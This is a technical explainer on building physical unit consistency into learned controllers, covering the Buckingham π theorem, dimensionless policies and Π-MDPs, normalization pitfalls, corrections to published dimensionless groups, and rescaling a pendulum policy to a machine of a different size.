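# Physical unit consistency in learned control policies and reward functions

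## Physical units, dimensions and learned controllers

A controller is the part of a machine that turns measurements into commands. In a robot arm, it reads joint angles and speeds and sets motor torques. A learned controller gets its rule for doing this from data or simulated practice instead of a formula written by an engineer. The rule is often a neural network, which receives and returns numbers without units, even though those numbers represent physical quantities. An angular speed of 2 may be in radians per second or revolutions per second, and a torque of 8 may be in newton-metres or foot-pounds. Physical unit consistency requires a controller, and the procedure that produced it, to treat the numbers as measurements, so that the machine's physical behavior doesn't depend on which units a programmer chose.

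### The control loop

Take a pendulum with a motor at its pivot: a bob of mass m on a light rod of length l, under gravity g. The motor has to swing the bob up and hold it upright. At each instant the *state* of the pendulum is its angle θ, measured from upright, and its angular speed θ̇. The *command* is the torque τ, the twist that the motor applies. The torque moves the pendulum, sensors measure the new state, the controller computes the next torque, and the loop goes round again. Girard (2023), in *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem*, writes the physics as

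m l² θ̈ − m g l sin θ = τ,

where θ̈ is the angular acceleration, and limits the motor to torques between −τ_max and τ_max.

A *policy* is the function that turns the state into a command. Girard distinguishes a feedback law f(x), which belongs to one particular pendulum, from the full policy π(x, c), which also takes the *context* c, the fixed quantities that define the problem. For the pendulum, these are the mass m, the length l, gravitational acceleration g, the torque limit τ_max and a number q that weights angle error relative to effort. A feedback law is the policy with the context fixed at one value. Learned controllers are typically feedback laws, because they are trained on one robot with one mass, which affects the result but is not an input. Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, also count the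 simulator's time step as context.

Training uses a *reward function*, a formula that rates how well the controller is doing. Girard minimizes a cost, the integral over time of q²θ² + τ², and a reward is just a cost with the opposite sign. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of methods for finding a policy by trial and error. The controller acts, the reward function scores the outcome, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored better, sometimes over millions of interactions.

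Girard's cost is a simple example of a unit problem. An angle is dimensionless and τ² is a torque squared, so the sum makes sense only if q, which looks like a plain tuning weight, has units of torque.

### Units and dimensions

A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as length; a *unit* is an agreed amount of it, such as the metre or the foot. In mechanics, the base dimensions are mass (M), length (L) and time (T), and the others are products of their powers. Embry-Riddle's textbook chapter *Dimensional Analysis* derives force as M L T⁻² and torque, a force times a lever arm, as M L² T⁻². An angle is an arc length divided by a radius, so its dimensions cancel.

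Botta and Jansson (2023), in *Types, equations, dimensions and the Pi theorem*, explain that a quantity has a dimension if it can be measured in some system of units and the resulting number changes predictably when the units change. Their example is a sheet of paper 20 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres high. In metres the numbers become 0.2 and 0.3, but the ratio of height to width is still 3/2. The ratio is dimensionless, provided both sides are measured in the same unit.

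In *Dimensionless machine learning*, Villar, Yao and colleagues (2022) store each quantity as a number and a list of exponents, one for each base unit. Two quantities can be added only if their lists match. Multiplying quantities adds their lists, and raising a quantity to a power multiplies its exponents by that power. Exponentials, logarithms and sines therefore accept only dimensionless arguments. For example, eˣ expands into 1 + x + x²/2 + …, so if x were a length, the series would add a length to an area.

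Quantities can be added only if they have the same dimensions and are expressed in the same unit. Even multiplying quantities gives wrong results when their base units disagree. Villar and colleagues give the example of a mass in grams, a length in inches, a force in newtons and a speed in kilometres per hour. Each unit is fine alone, but the newton is defined using seconds, while the speed uses hours. A system whose base units agree throughout, such as the SI, is called *coherent*.

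These rules also cannot distinguish between quantities that have the same dimension. Energy and torque both have the dimension M L² T⁻², so a program that sends an energy value to a motor as a torque command passes a dimensional check.

A constant in a formula can also have units that aren't written. Embry-Riddle contrasts V² = U² + 2gs, for the speed V of a body that started at speed U and has fallen a distance s, with V² = U² + 19.62s. The second equation is correct for metres and seconds near the Earth's surface. In feet the constant would have to be about 64.4, but a reader can't tell from the formula which units to use. A trained network has thousands of such constants. Villar, Hogg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards fully covariant machine learning*, argue that the weights in its outer layers implicitly have units, since they must cancel the units of the inputs before the network can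 apply any nonlinear function.

### The Buckingham π theorem

The main tool for dealing with this is a theorem named after the physicist Edgar Buckingham. Suppose a relation among n quantities holds in every coherent system of units, and the quantities involve d independent dimensions. Then one can rewrite it as a relation among n − d *dimensionless groups*, which are products of powers of the quantities in which all dimensions cancel.

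For the pendulum, look for a group that contains the torque: τ mᵃ lᵇ gᶜ, with the exponents still unknown. Torque is M L² T⁻², and g is L T⁻². The total exponent of each base dimension has to vanish:

- mass: 1 + a = 0
- length: 2 + b + c = 0
- time: −2 − 2c = 0

The time equation gives c = −1, the mass equation gives a = −1, and the length equation then gives b = −1. The resulting group is τ/(m g l). Gravity exerts its largest torque, m g l, when the pendulum is horizontal, so the group is the motor's torque as a fraction of that maximum. The same procedure for the angular speed yields θ̇√(l/g).

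Why does the theorem hold? Because the relation works in any units, one may choose the most convenient ones. Let the bob's own mass be the unit of mass, the rod the unit of length, and √(l/g) the unit of time. In this system m, l and g all have the value 1. The torque has the value τ/(m g l), and every other quantity likewise turns into its dimensionless group. Three of the policy's arguments are now the constant 1 and can go, which leaves

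τ/(m g l) = π*(θ, θ̇√(l/g), q/(m g l), τ_max/(m g l)).

Eight quantities with three dimensions have been reduced to five groups. The general proof works the same way, as long as d of the quantities have independent dimensions, so that the linear system has a solution. Only independent dimensions reduce the number of groups. Three velocities involve both metres and seconds, but always in the same combination, so they form two groups, not one.

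Miyamoto (2026) gives a compact general version in *A linear-algebraic formulation of dimensional analysis with constraints*. Taking logarithms turns products into sums and a change of units into a shift of the logarithms. The dimensionless groups are the combinations that no such shift changes, and their number is n minus the rank of the exponent matrix. Logarithms require positive quantities, which is a problem for an angle or a torque that crosses zero. The argument from convenient units avoids this because it only requires m, l and g to be positive.

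The groups are not unique, because any invertible recombination of their exponent vectors gives an equally valid set (*The Algebra of Units*, 2026). Girard uses this freedom at one point to work with τ_max/q, which compares the torque limit directly with the cost weight.

The pendulum policy went from seven arguments to four, which would shrink a table with ten values for each argument from ten million entries to ten thousand. Botta and Jansson note that the effort of sampling typically grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

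The theorem does not supply the function itself. Miyamoto illustrates this with a body of mass m falling from rest against a drag force kv, where v is its speed. Dimensional analysis reduces the five quantities to the two groups vk/(mg) and kt/m, where t is the time since release. Finding that the first group equals 1 − e^(−kt/m) requires solving Newton's equation. For a controller, π* must still be computed or learned.

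It also assumes that the list of quantities is complete. Villar and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using a regression that respects units to predict the intensity of a hot body's radiation from the wavelength, the temperature, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant. The regression could not fit the data, because the true formula also contains Planck's constant. When they let it add one constant of unknown dimensions, it found one with the same units and roughly the same value as a combination of Planck's constant and the other constants. The failure was visible in this toy problem with a known answer, but a missing variable in a controller may well go unnoticed.

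### Three meanings of unit consistency

People describe source code, functions and whole learning methods as unit-consistent. These are different claims, and any of them can be true when another is false.

Code is *type-correct* when it adds and compares only quantities of the same dimension in the same unit. Ordinary compilers treat lengths and times alike as real numbers and do not check this, but some tools do. *Incremental units-of-measure verification* (2024) describes annotations for Fortran programs, in which the programmer marks one variable as metres and another as seconds. A function that doubles its argument can stay generic, accepting either variable and returning a value in the same unit. The tool infers that the literal 2 has no unit.

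A function is *unit-equivariant* when its output changes by the right conversion factor whenever the units of its inputs change. Villar and colleagues write this as f(g·x) = g·f(x), where g is a set of rescaling factors. Replacing the kilogram with the gram and the metre with the centimetre turns an energy of 2.9 joules into 2.9 × 10⁷ g cm²/s². Another of their examples is a function that computes a duration and an energy from an acceleration, a length and a mass. If the new unit of time is one fifth as long as the old one, the number for the acceleration is divided by 25 and the other two inputs stay the same. The number for the duration must then be multiplied by 5, and the number for the energy divided by 25.

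*A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (2026) builds on a theorem by the computer scientist Andrew Kennedy that connects the two properties. When the inputs of a well-typed program are rescaled, its output rescales by exactly the factor given by its type. But this guarantee holds only for programs that are generic in their units, and a constant with a unit breaks it.

Suppose a controller computes τ = −kθ, with k declared in the code as 5 newton-metres. Every line is type-correct, but the controller is not unit-equivariant as a function of θ alone. If the torque unit changes to foot-pounds, the angle stays the same number, so the function still returns −5θ, when the correct answer is now about −3.69θ. No non-constant function from an angle alone to a torque can be unit-equivariant, because the output's dimensions must be ones that can be built from the inputs' dimensions. Making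 k an input as well makes the controller unit-equivariant.

A strict unit checker can also reject a function that is unit-equivariant. For example, exp(ln m + ln l + ln g) equals m g l and rescales as a torque should, but the checker will reject it because it takes the logarithm of a mass.

Equivariance also covers only coherent changes of units. If someone converts the rod's length to feet but leaves g in metres per second squared, the function receives numbers that don't describe any pendulum, and neither the definition nor Kennedy's theorem guarantees anything about the output. This gap is serious in practice because conversion is where the errors occur, which is the observation that *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* starts from.

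A *unit-invariant method* is an algorithm that reaches the same physical result whichever units its numbers are in. Principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most, is a standard counterexample. Villar and colleagues quote the physicist David MacKay's complaint that changing the unit of one variable changes all the components. They add that the method works correctly when all the columns of the data share a unit.

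A method can lack this property even when everything it produces is unit-equivariant. Suppose a learner adjusts the pure number α in τ = α m g l to match a demonstrated torque of 5 newton-metres, on a pendulum with m g l = 10 newton-metres. The correct value is α = 0.5. The learner starts at zero and follows the gradient of the squared error with a step size of 0.001. After ten steps, α is about 0.45. If mass is measured in tonnes instead, the same torques become 0.005 and 0.01, and α is about one millionth after ten steps. Both learned controllers are unit-equivariant functions, but the second applies almost no torque. The cause is again a constant with a hidden unit. The step size should have the dimension of one over torque squared, but the code stored it as a bare 0.001.

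Least squares shows the reverse case, in which a unit-invariant method produces a function that is not unit-equivariant in θ. When it fits k in τ = −kθ to recorded pairs of angle and torque, converting the torques to foot-pounds converts k by the same factor. But the fitted function stores k as a fixed number, which does not adjust when the units of θ change.

### A change of units and a change of size

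The discussion so far has described one pendulum in different ways. A longer pendulum is a different machine that swings more slowly and needs a stronger motor, but the algebra is the same.

Two of Girard's test cases illustrate this. Pendulum A has a mass of 1 kilogram, a length of 1 metre, a torque limit of 5 newton-metres and a cost weight q of 1 newton-metre, with g rounded to 10 metres per second squared. Pendulum B has the same mass and g, but its length is 2 metres, its torque limit is 10 newton-metres and its cost weight is 2 newton-metres. If pendulum A is measured with half a metre as the unit of length and 1/√2 of a second as the unit of time, its length becomes 2, its gravity 10 × 2 × ½ = 10, its torque limit 5 × 4 × ½ = 10 and its cost weight 1 × 4 × ½ = 2. These are the same numbers that describe pendulum B in SI units.

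A function that receives only numbers must return the same number in both situations, say 10. That is 5 newton-metres on the short pendulum in the odd units, and 10 newton-metres on the long one in SI units. Each torque is half of m g l for its pendulum. So a policy that handles every change of units correctly also handles this change of size correctly, however it works internally.

The method works only if A and B are *dimensionally similar*, meaning that the dimensionless groups of their contexts have equal values. Here τ_max/(m g l) is 0.5 and q/(m g l) is 0.1 for both pendulums. If the long pendulum had the small motor of 5 newton-metres, its torque ratio would drop to 0.25. No choice of units could then turn one machine into the other, and we could not infer what is right for B from what is right for A.

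Engineers understood the practical side of this long before learned controllers existed. Botta and Jansson recall that the question driving the theory was when one can infer the drag on a ship from the drag measured on a 1:50 model in a water channel.

Physicists distinguish between passive and active symmetries. Villar and colleagues call the freedom to choose units a *passive symmetry*, which is exact by definition because it concerns only the description. An *active symmetry* is a claim about what happens when someone changes the physical system, so experiments can refute it. The two coincide mathematically if every relevant quantity changes together, but this is hard to achieve in practice. A builder can double the length of a pendulum's rod and fit a bigger motor, but can't make bearing friction and air drag scale as required. If those forces matter, the original and enlarged pendulums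 are not physically similar.

Anyone who plans to rely on unit consistency in a real machine still needs to know whether it can be built into a learned controller or only checked afterwards, which errors it prevents, and how a controller whose units are all consistent can still do harm.

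## Building unit consistency into a policy

A designer can make a learned policy respect units by changing the neural network's inputs and how its output is processed, while leaving the network itself unchanged. An ordinary network needs these changes because each neuron multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function such as tanh, so its output depends on the units of the inputs. If a tanh neuron receives a mass and a length, each with a weight of 0.01, then for a pendulum of 1 kilogram and 1 metre the sum is 0.02 and the output is also about 0.02. If someone enters the same pendulum's length in centimetres, the sum becomes 1.01 and the output 0.77.

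No conversion factor can correct this afterwards, because the right factor would differ from one pendulum to the next. The neuron adds a mass to a length and passes the sum to tanh, which, like the exponential in the previous section, accepts only dimensionless numbers. Villar and colleagues give this as their reason for not passing raw inputs to nonlinear functions.

### Hidden constants

Someone could reply that the weights have implicit units, as the previous section mentioned. Let the first weight be 0.01 per kilogram and the second 0.01 per metre, and let the weights of the last layer be in newton-metres. Now every sum adds like to like, and the network returns a torque. The reply is correct, but it makes the requirement empty. Take any rule F that turns numbers into numbers, and write

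τ = τ₀ F(θ, θ̇/ω₀), with τ₀ = 1 newton-metre and ω₀ = 1 radian per second.

The units in this formula balance for any F, whether it comes from a good controller or a table of random numbers. Requiring only that the units balance therefore excludes no controller.

Requiring unit consistency constrains a policy only if the learner cannot introduce its own dimensional constants, such as τ₀ and ω₀. Every dimensional quantity has to be an explicit input, and every learned coefficient has to be a pure number. A pendulum controller must then build its torque scale from the pendulum's mass, length, gravity or torque limit, and the same F has to work for both heavy and light pendulums.

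This constraint can exclude many formulas, as the radiation example from the previous section shows. Without Planck's constant, the four inputs (wavelength λ, temperature T, the speed of light c and Boltzmann's constant k_B) form no dimensionless group, so the only formula left is a pure number times c k_B T/λ⁴. Villar and colleagues point out that it fits the data at long wavelengths but fails at short ones. A controller that lacks a relevant input, such as the friction in a joint, would likewise have to take a wrong form.

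The inputs may have to include software constants as well as physical quantities. For a simulation of vegetation on dry land, Villar and colleagues included the integration time step and the grid spacing with inputs such as rainfall and soil properties. The 16 parameters, expressed in four base units, gave 12 dimensionless features. A linear regression on these features and their inverses predicted the final plant density with about half the mean squared error of a regression on the raw parameters and their inverses.

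Villar and colleagues compare the problem of checking whether a list of inputs is complete to causal inference, where researchers intervene and watch what changes. In their example, an experimenter rotates a protein and folds it again. If it folds differently, the inputs lack some direction, perhaps that of gravity. The equivalent test for units would be to build or simulate a rescaled machine and compare its motion with the original's in dimensionless form.

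### From measured quantities to pure numbers and back

The construction in *Dimensionless machine learning* has four steps. The first records the dimension of every input as a list of exponents. For the pendulum policy these are:

| Input | M | L | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| angle θ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| angular speed θ̇ | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| mass m | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| length l | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gravity g | 0 | 1 | −2 |
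| cost weight q | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| torque limit τ_max | 1 | 2 | −2 |

The second step is to solve for the dimensionless groups, as in the derivation of τ/(m g l), but with only whole-number exponents. Villar and colleagues use the Smith normal form, a matrix form used to solve linear equations in whole numbers. Four features are enough for the pendulum, though a designer can also use every dimensionless product up to some size.

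In the third step, an ordinary network takes these features instead of the raw inputs and returns a dimensionless number η. The last step, the *decoder*, multiplies η by a product of inputs that has the dimension of the output. For a torque, this product can be m g l. Changing units does not affect the features, so η stays the same, while m g l converts as a torque should.

The multiplier isn't unique. The torque limit τ_max could replace m g l, but the network would then have to learn a different function. Villar and colleagues suggest training one model for each multiplier and combining them. *Dimensionally consistent surrogate modelling through dimensional analysis and harmonic expansions* (2026) uses the same general form for surrogate models of a physical system's response, multiplying a product of powers that has the target's dimension by a function of dimensionless groups.

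A decoder exists only if the output's list of exponents lies in the *span* of the inputs' lists. This condition ruled out computing a torque from an angle alone. A typical pendulum network also takes the angular speed as an input, but that introduces time but neither mass nor length, so the network can be unit-consistent only by always returning zero.

Restricting exponents to whole numbers is a bigger problem for control than for prediction. In the table, time enters m, l, g, q and τ_max only through even exponents, so θ̇ can then appear in a dimensionless product only to an even power. The simplest such feature, θ̇² l/g, has the same value whether the pendulum swings left or right, and a controller must distinguish the two. Fractional exponents solve the problem, since θ̇√(l/g) keeps the sign and is well defined as long as l and g are positive. Girard allows fractional exponents from the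 start. The decoder sometimes needs them too, for example to build a duration from l and g.

Villar and colleagues tested their construction on prediction, not control. In one test, they used regression to find the formula for the energy of a bob on a spring. Of the 187,500 candidate terms, which were products of low powers of the inputs, only 286 were dimensionless. Regression on these 286 terms recovered the formula to machine precision. When 500 randomly chosen terms with dimensions were added, the error on new data was ten times larger and the regression no longer found the right coefficients.

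Another of their tests is closer to robotics. Networks had to predict the motion of two springy pendulums, one hung from the other, over 60 time steps. On pendulums like those in the training data, the network with dimensionless inputs did slightly worse than a strong conventional one, with an average relative error of 0.0061 against 0.0055. The researchers then multiplied every input that contains mass by a common factor between 3 and 7, which amounts to a change of units. The conventional network's error rose to 0.37, while the dimensionless network's rose only to 0.0089. When the masses, spring constants and lengths came from a wider range than in training, which also changes the dimensionless groups, the error was 0.19 for the conventional network and 0.044 for the dimensionless one.

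One can also try to impose unit consistency on an ordinary network after training it. For rotations, a standard method is to apply the network to rotated copies of the input, rotate the answers back and average them. This doesn't carry over directly to units, because unit factors range from near zero to infinity and no uniform probability distribution covers that range. In *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics*, Zhou, Foit and colleagues (2026) tested three substitutes on the rescaling of units and on the symmetry of special relativity. One of them, which maps each input to a few standard representatives before applying the network, improved results by orders of magnitude on data unlike the training data but brought no consistent gain on familiar data. A projection fitted to the data could help in both cases, but models trained from the start on invariant features, which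 for units are dimensionless groups, matched or beat the projection.

### Girard's theorem and the Π-MDP

Girard proves a version for policies. Let a policy u = π(x, c) have n state variables and p context variables. Suppose it is *physically meaningful*, so that it holds in any system of units, as a rule for computing a force does and a policy for playing chess does not. Suppose also that its quantities involve d dimensions, and that d of the context variables contain these dimensions independently. Under these conditions, his Theorem 1 allows us to write the policy as

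π(x, c) = T_u(c)⁻¹ π*(T_x(c) x, T_c(c) c),

where π* has n + p − d arguments instead of n + p. The matrices T_x and T_u are diagonal, and they multiply each state variable and each command by powers of the d chosen context variables. T_c does the same for the rest of the context. For the pendulum, with m, l and g as the chosen variables, this gives the four-argument policy from the previous section. The proof applies the Buckingham π theorem to each command separately.

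The theorem assumes that the policy respects units. The optimal policy does if c includes everything the optimum depends on, but a network trained on raw numbers may not. The d arguments that the theorem removes all come from the context, not the state. A network trained on a single pendulum has no context inputs to remove, so its learning task stays the same size. The benefit is that the policy may be reusable on other machines, which the next section covers.

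Charvet, Stein and Murray-Smith (2025), in *Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes*, bring the idea into reinforcement learning. The field usually models a task as a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule f that gives the next state (or its probabilities) from the present state and action, and a reward function. In a contextual MDP, f also depends on a context that stays fixed during an episode. A *Π-MDP* is a contextual MDP whose states and actions have become dimensionless groups. If Φ is the conversion for the current context, each step of control runs as follows:

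1. Φ converts the measured state into dimensionless numbers.
2. The policy computes a dimensionless action from them.
3. Φ⁻¹ converts the action into a force or torque, using the same context.
4. The machine moves, and the reward function scores the new state in its natural units.

The preprint formally defines the dimensionless dynamics as f ∘ Φ, which would apply f to dimensionless numbers, but f takes inputs in physical units such as metres and seconds. The steps above imply Φ ∘ f ∘ Φ⁻¹ instead, which converts the dimensionless values back to physical units, applies the dynamics f, and makes the result dimensionless again.

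Charvet and colleagues build unit consistency into PILCO, an existing algorithm that learns a probabilistic model of the machine and uses its predictions to improve the policy. In their variant, Π-PILCO, both the model and the policy work on dimensionless numbers. The algorithm converts each predicted state back to physical units before computing the reward, so the reward function keeps its original units.

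Their context for the cartpole, a pole hinged on a cart that the controller pushes along a track, consists of the pole's length, the pole's mass and gravity. These three variables have independent dimensions, so they can't be combined into a dimensionless context. This is true only because the list omits the cart's mass, any limit on the force, and friction, which the researchers left out because it had little effect. The ratio of the cart's mass to the pole's is a dimensionless group, and it changes when only the pole gets heavier. *Direct transfer of optimized controllers to similar systems using dimensionless MPC* (2025) has a more complete formulation, in which the remaining parameters stay in the dimensionless dynamics as groups of their own.

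### Normalized observations and actions

Most practitioners already give their networks dimensionless numbers, but in another way. They subtract from each observation its average over the training data and divide by its standard deviation. The network returns an action between −1 and 1, which the software multiplies by the maximum torque. This protects training against the choice of units. If the speeds in the training data were in degrees per second instead of radians per second, their average and standard deviation would change by the same factor, and the network would receive the same numbers.

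Normalizing observations with stored training statistics doesn't prepare the policy for another machine, because those statistics are hidden constants specific to the training machine. Of the two similar pendulums from the previous section, A has a length of 1 metre and a torque limit of 5 newton-metres, and B has 2 metres and 10 newton-metres. Suppose the angular speed during training on A had an average of zero and a standard deviation of 3 radians per second, so that a speed of 3 is normalized to 1. Pendulum B swings more slowly by a factor of √2, so the corresponding speed is 2.12. A's statistics turn this into 0.71, and the policy responds as if the pendulum were moving too slowly. The dimensionless group θ̇√(l/g) equals 0.95 in both cases.

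The action has the same problem. An output of 0.8 means 4 newton-metres on A, which is 0.4 of m g l. On B, 0.4 of m g l is 8 newton-metres, but software that still uses A's stored torque limit applies only 4. Reading B's own limit removes this error, because τ_max is then an explicit input and the decoder can validly multiply by it. Recomputing the observation statistics on B is a less reliable fix, because they depend on how the machine moves, and therefore on how well an existing controller works.

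Villar and colleagues describe their dimensionless features as a replacement for this normalization step. A designer who still wants inputs of similar size can standardize the features after the conversion. The average of a dimensionless group is a pure number, so it doesn't tie the policy to any machine's units.

### Checking the printed groups

Deriving these groups by hand is error-prone, even for specialists. Several of the printed ones still have a dimension when one recomputes them:

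| Quantity | Source | Printed group | Dimension left over | Correct group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pendulum torque u | Charvet and colleagues | u/(M g) | L | u/(M g L) |
| pendulum angular speed | Charvet and colleagues | θ̇² g/L | T⁻⁴ | θ̇² L/g |
| pendulum angular acceleration | Charvet and colleagues | θ̈ g/L | T⁻⁴ | θ̈ L/g |
| speed of the cart | Charvet and colleagues | ẋ/L | T⁻¹ | ẋ/√(g L) |
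| angular speed of the cartpole | Charvet and colleagues | θ̇√(g/L) | T⁻² | θ̇√(L/g) |
| forward reward weight w_f | Pascoa and colleagues | w_f √(g/l₀³) | L⁻² | w_f √(g l₀) |

(In the printed groups, M and L are the mass and length of the pole. In the column of leftover dimensions, L and T are length and time.)

The torque error comes from the input to the calculation. Charvet and colleagues list the pendulum's torque as M L T⁻², the dimension of a force, and u/(M g) is the correct result for a force. The same expression is right for the cartpole, where the command is a force. The angular speed error is in the printed result. The printed equations for the exponents are correct, and if the exponent of g is 1, as the researchers choose, they give −1 for the length and −2 for θ̇, but the printed result has +2 for θ̇. For the speed of the cart, the appendix has a correct dimensionless group,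 ẋ²/(g L), but it disagrees with the table in the main text and loses the direction of motion.

Training could not have revealed the torque error because the training pendulum is 1 metre long, which makes u/(M g) and u/(M g L) numerically equal. On a 2-metre pendulum, a decoder based on the printed group, u/(M g), would return half the correct torque.

The last row concerns HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, for which Pascoa and colleagues tabulate the whole context. Every factor in their table cancels the stated dimension of its quantity except the factor for the weight w_f. The stated dimension of w_f is L⁻¹ T, and its factor √(g/l₀³), where l₀ is a leg length, has dimension L⁻¹ T⁻¹, so their product has dimension L⁻². The stated dimension suits a reward that the simulator adds up step by step, but the printed reward is an integral over time, for which w_f would need the dimension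 L⁻¹ and the factor l₀.

This error doesn't affect the formula Pascoa and colleagues use to rescale their policy, because that formula depends only on the mass, the leg length and gravity. The error may also be absent from their code. They report that the rescaled policy did as well on similar runners as on the original. If the code had rescaled w_f by the printed factor, a runner twice as large would have earned four times the forward reward per step, so the code probably does something else. The results that Charvet and colleagues report do not show what their code computes for their groups.

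A computer can avoid most of these errors by solving for the exponents. Pascoa and colleagues themselves give the formula, which inverts the 3 × 3 matrix of the three scaling variables' exponents, multiplies the result by the exponents of the quantity in question, and changes the sign. For w_f this gives exponents of ½ for l₀ and ½ for g, which is √(g l₀). *AI Buckingham* (2026), a system that searches for scaling laws, finds its dimensionless groups with a routine from the algebra package SymPy. The routine computes the null space of the exponent matrix, which is the set of all exponent lists that make the units cancel.

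A solver that is given the dimension of a force for a torque will return u/(M g) without an error. An automatic test that rescales the inputs at random and checks that the groups stay constant will also miss the mistake if it uses the same list of dimensions. The equation of motion provides an independent check. Dividing the pendulum's equation by m g l turns the gravity term into sin θ and the torque term into τ/(m g l).

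### What the designer has to know

The conversion requires the context both during training and whenever the controller runs. Charvet and colleagues call this the main weakness of their approach. Any error in the context affects the command. If the estimate of l is 10 percent too high, the multiplier m g l is also 10 percent too high, and θ̇√(l/g) is about 5 percent too high. Charvet's doctoral thesis, *Dimensionless Bayesian Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), relaxes the requirement by treating unmeasured context variables as hidden quantities of known dimension, whose values a probabilistic model infers from data. Only one of the method's two versions needs measurements of these variables during training. The thesis tests this method on a simple pendulum.

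The designer also has to know the dimension of every input. That is easy for joint angles and speeds, but Charvet and colleagues warn that it can be impractical for systems with many variables. Villar and colleagues expect little benefit from unit consistency in ordinary image recognition, where every input is a pixel intensity and the relevant physical quantities are unknown. A robot policy that works directly from camera images would face the same problem.

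The scaling variables must all be nonzero, because otherwise Girard's matrices have no inverse. For a robot arm in orbit, g is practically zero and √(l/g) grows without limit. A designer could instead choose m, l and τ_max as scaling variables, which makes √(m l²/τ_max) the unit of time. Gravity then enters through m g l/τ_max, which can safely be zero.

### Finding the groups from data

*Automated dimensional analysis for PDEs* (2026) stresses that even when all the dimensions are known, there is still a choice of dimensionless groups. Every basis carries the same information, but the choice can matter a good deal when data is limited, because a network learns more easily if one group already captures most of the effect.

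Researchers have therefore used data to choose among the admissible groups. Constantine, del Rosario and Iaccarino (2017), in *Data-driven dimensional analysis*, expressed the problem in linear algebra and looked for groups that are both unique and relevant to the measured outcome. Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi*, constrained the search with the Buckingham Pi theorem. One of their methods requires the groups to appear as coefficients in a differential equation with few terms. Charvet and colleagues suggest these methods for systems too large to analyze by hand.

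*A Tutorial on Dimensionless Learning* (2025) gives a small example with a known answer. Seven inputs combine into three basis groups, and the output is 2 + Π + 2Π², where Π is a product of powers of the basis groups. A network receives the logarithms of the three groups, so finding Π reduces to finding a weighted sum. *AI Buckingham* covers the general problem. Every choice of powers gives an admissible group, so there are infinitely many, and only data can show which are relevant. All of these methods need the dimensions of the inputs.

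*The Algebra of Units* recovers the dimensionless groups without a list of dimensions. The method needs measurements of each operating condition at several physical scales. The dimensionless groups are constant within each set of measurements, so all the variation comes from the scales. The method takes logarithms, subtracts each set's average, and uses a standard matrix decomposition to separate the directions in which the data vary from those in which they don't. The constant directions are the exponents of the dimensionless groups. A search over small whole numbers then turns them into groups that an engineer would recognize. On 16,000 synthetic measurements of a compressor, with five variables and two base dimensions, the method recovered the three standard groups to numerical precision.

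The data came from a formula, though, and it was known which measurements belonged to the same operating condition. One of the groups compares blade speed with the speed of sound. To keep it constant on a real compressor while changing size and rotational speed independently, an experimenter would have to change the gas or its temperature. For a robot, the method would require several machines of different sizes in states that are equal in dimensionless terms, and an engineer who can arrange that already knows most of what the method is supposed to find.

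## Reusing a policy on a machine of another size

A controller trained on one pendulum can swing up a longer or heavier one without retraining, provided the two pendulums are dimensionally similar. The formula for this is Theorem 2 in Girard's paper. Suppose a feedback law f_a solves a control problem in context c_a. The law that solves the same problem in context c_b is then

f_b(x) = T_u(c_b)⁻¹ T_u(c_a) f_a(T_x(c_a)⁻¹ T_x(c_b) x), if T_c(c_a) c_a = T_c(c_b) c_b.

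The matrices from the previous section make states, commands and contexts dimensionless. The condition on the right is dimensional similarity. Inside the brackets, T_x(c_b) makes the new machine's state dimensionless, and T_x(c_a)⁻¹ turns the result into the corresponding state of the old machine. The old law computes a command for that state, and the two matrices in front convert that command into the corresponding one for the new machine.

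Both laws are slices of one dimensionless policy π*. Similarity means that the slices lie at the same place, so the laws are the same function in dimensionless form. This proof holds whatever the internal form of f_a, which can be a lookup table, a neural network or a rule that switches abruptly from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other.

### The rescaling in numbers

For a pendulum, the matrices reduce to two multiplications:

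f_b(θ, θ̇) = (m_b g_b l_b / m_a g_a l_a) · f_a(θ, θ̇ √(l_b g_a / l_a g_b)).

Pendulums A and B from the first section are Girard's contexts a and b. B has twice A's length, torque limit and cost weight, with the same mass and gravity. The controller for B therefore multiplies the measured angular speed by √2, passes the result and the unchanged angle to A's law, and doubles the torque that the law returns.

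Girard checks the theorem on a case with a known solution, the linear quadratic regulator. This is the optimal controller for a pendulum that stays close to upright and has no torque limit. With G = m g l, it is

τ = −k₁θ − k₂θ̇, where k₁ = G + √(G² + q²) and k₂ = √(2 m l² k₁).

(The main text prints the formula without the minus signs, which would push the pendulum over. The derivation in the appendix has them. A check of dimensions can't detect this kind of mistake.)

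For A, k₁ is 20.05 newton-metres per radian and k₂ is 6.33 newton-metre-seconds per radian. For B, they are 40.10 and 17.91. Suppose B leans by 0.1 radian and is falling further at 0.2 radian per second. B's own formula gives a torque of −7.59 newton-metres. The transferred controller passes the angle, 0.1, and the rescaled rate, 0.283, to A's law, which gives −3.80, and doubles the result to −7.59.

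Using A's law on B without rescaling is much worse than expected from the factor of two. Near the upright position, gravity pushes B over with 20 newton-metres per radian of lean and A's law pushes back with 20.05, so B would fall if its rod were a centimetre longer. B would need more than two minutes to reduce a small lean by two thirds, compared with about one second under the rescaled law.

The theorem implies that rescaling preserves a controller's bad behavior as well as its good behavior. If A's controller fails from some starting position and speed, the rescaled controller fails on B from the corresponding position and speed.

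### What else has to be rescaled

The context includes the cost weights as well as the machine, because the weights help determine which policy is optimal. Similarity therefore requires scaling the weights too. If an engineer builds B but leaves q at 1 newton-metre, q/(m g l) falls from 0.1 to 0.05. The transferred law then keeps the old balance between angle error and effort, which is no longer optimal for the cost function as written. In the version of the task that Pascoa and colleagues use, the weight on squared torque has to shrink by a factor of 5.7 when the length doubles, because the torques double and everything takes √2 times as long.

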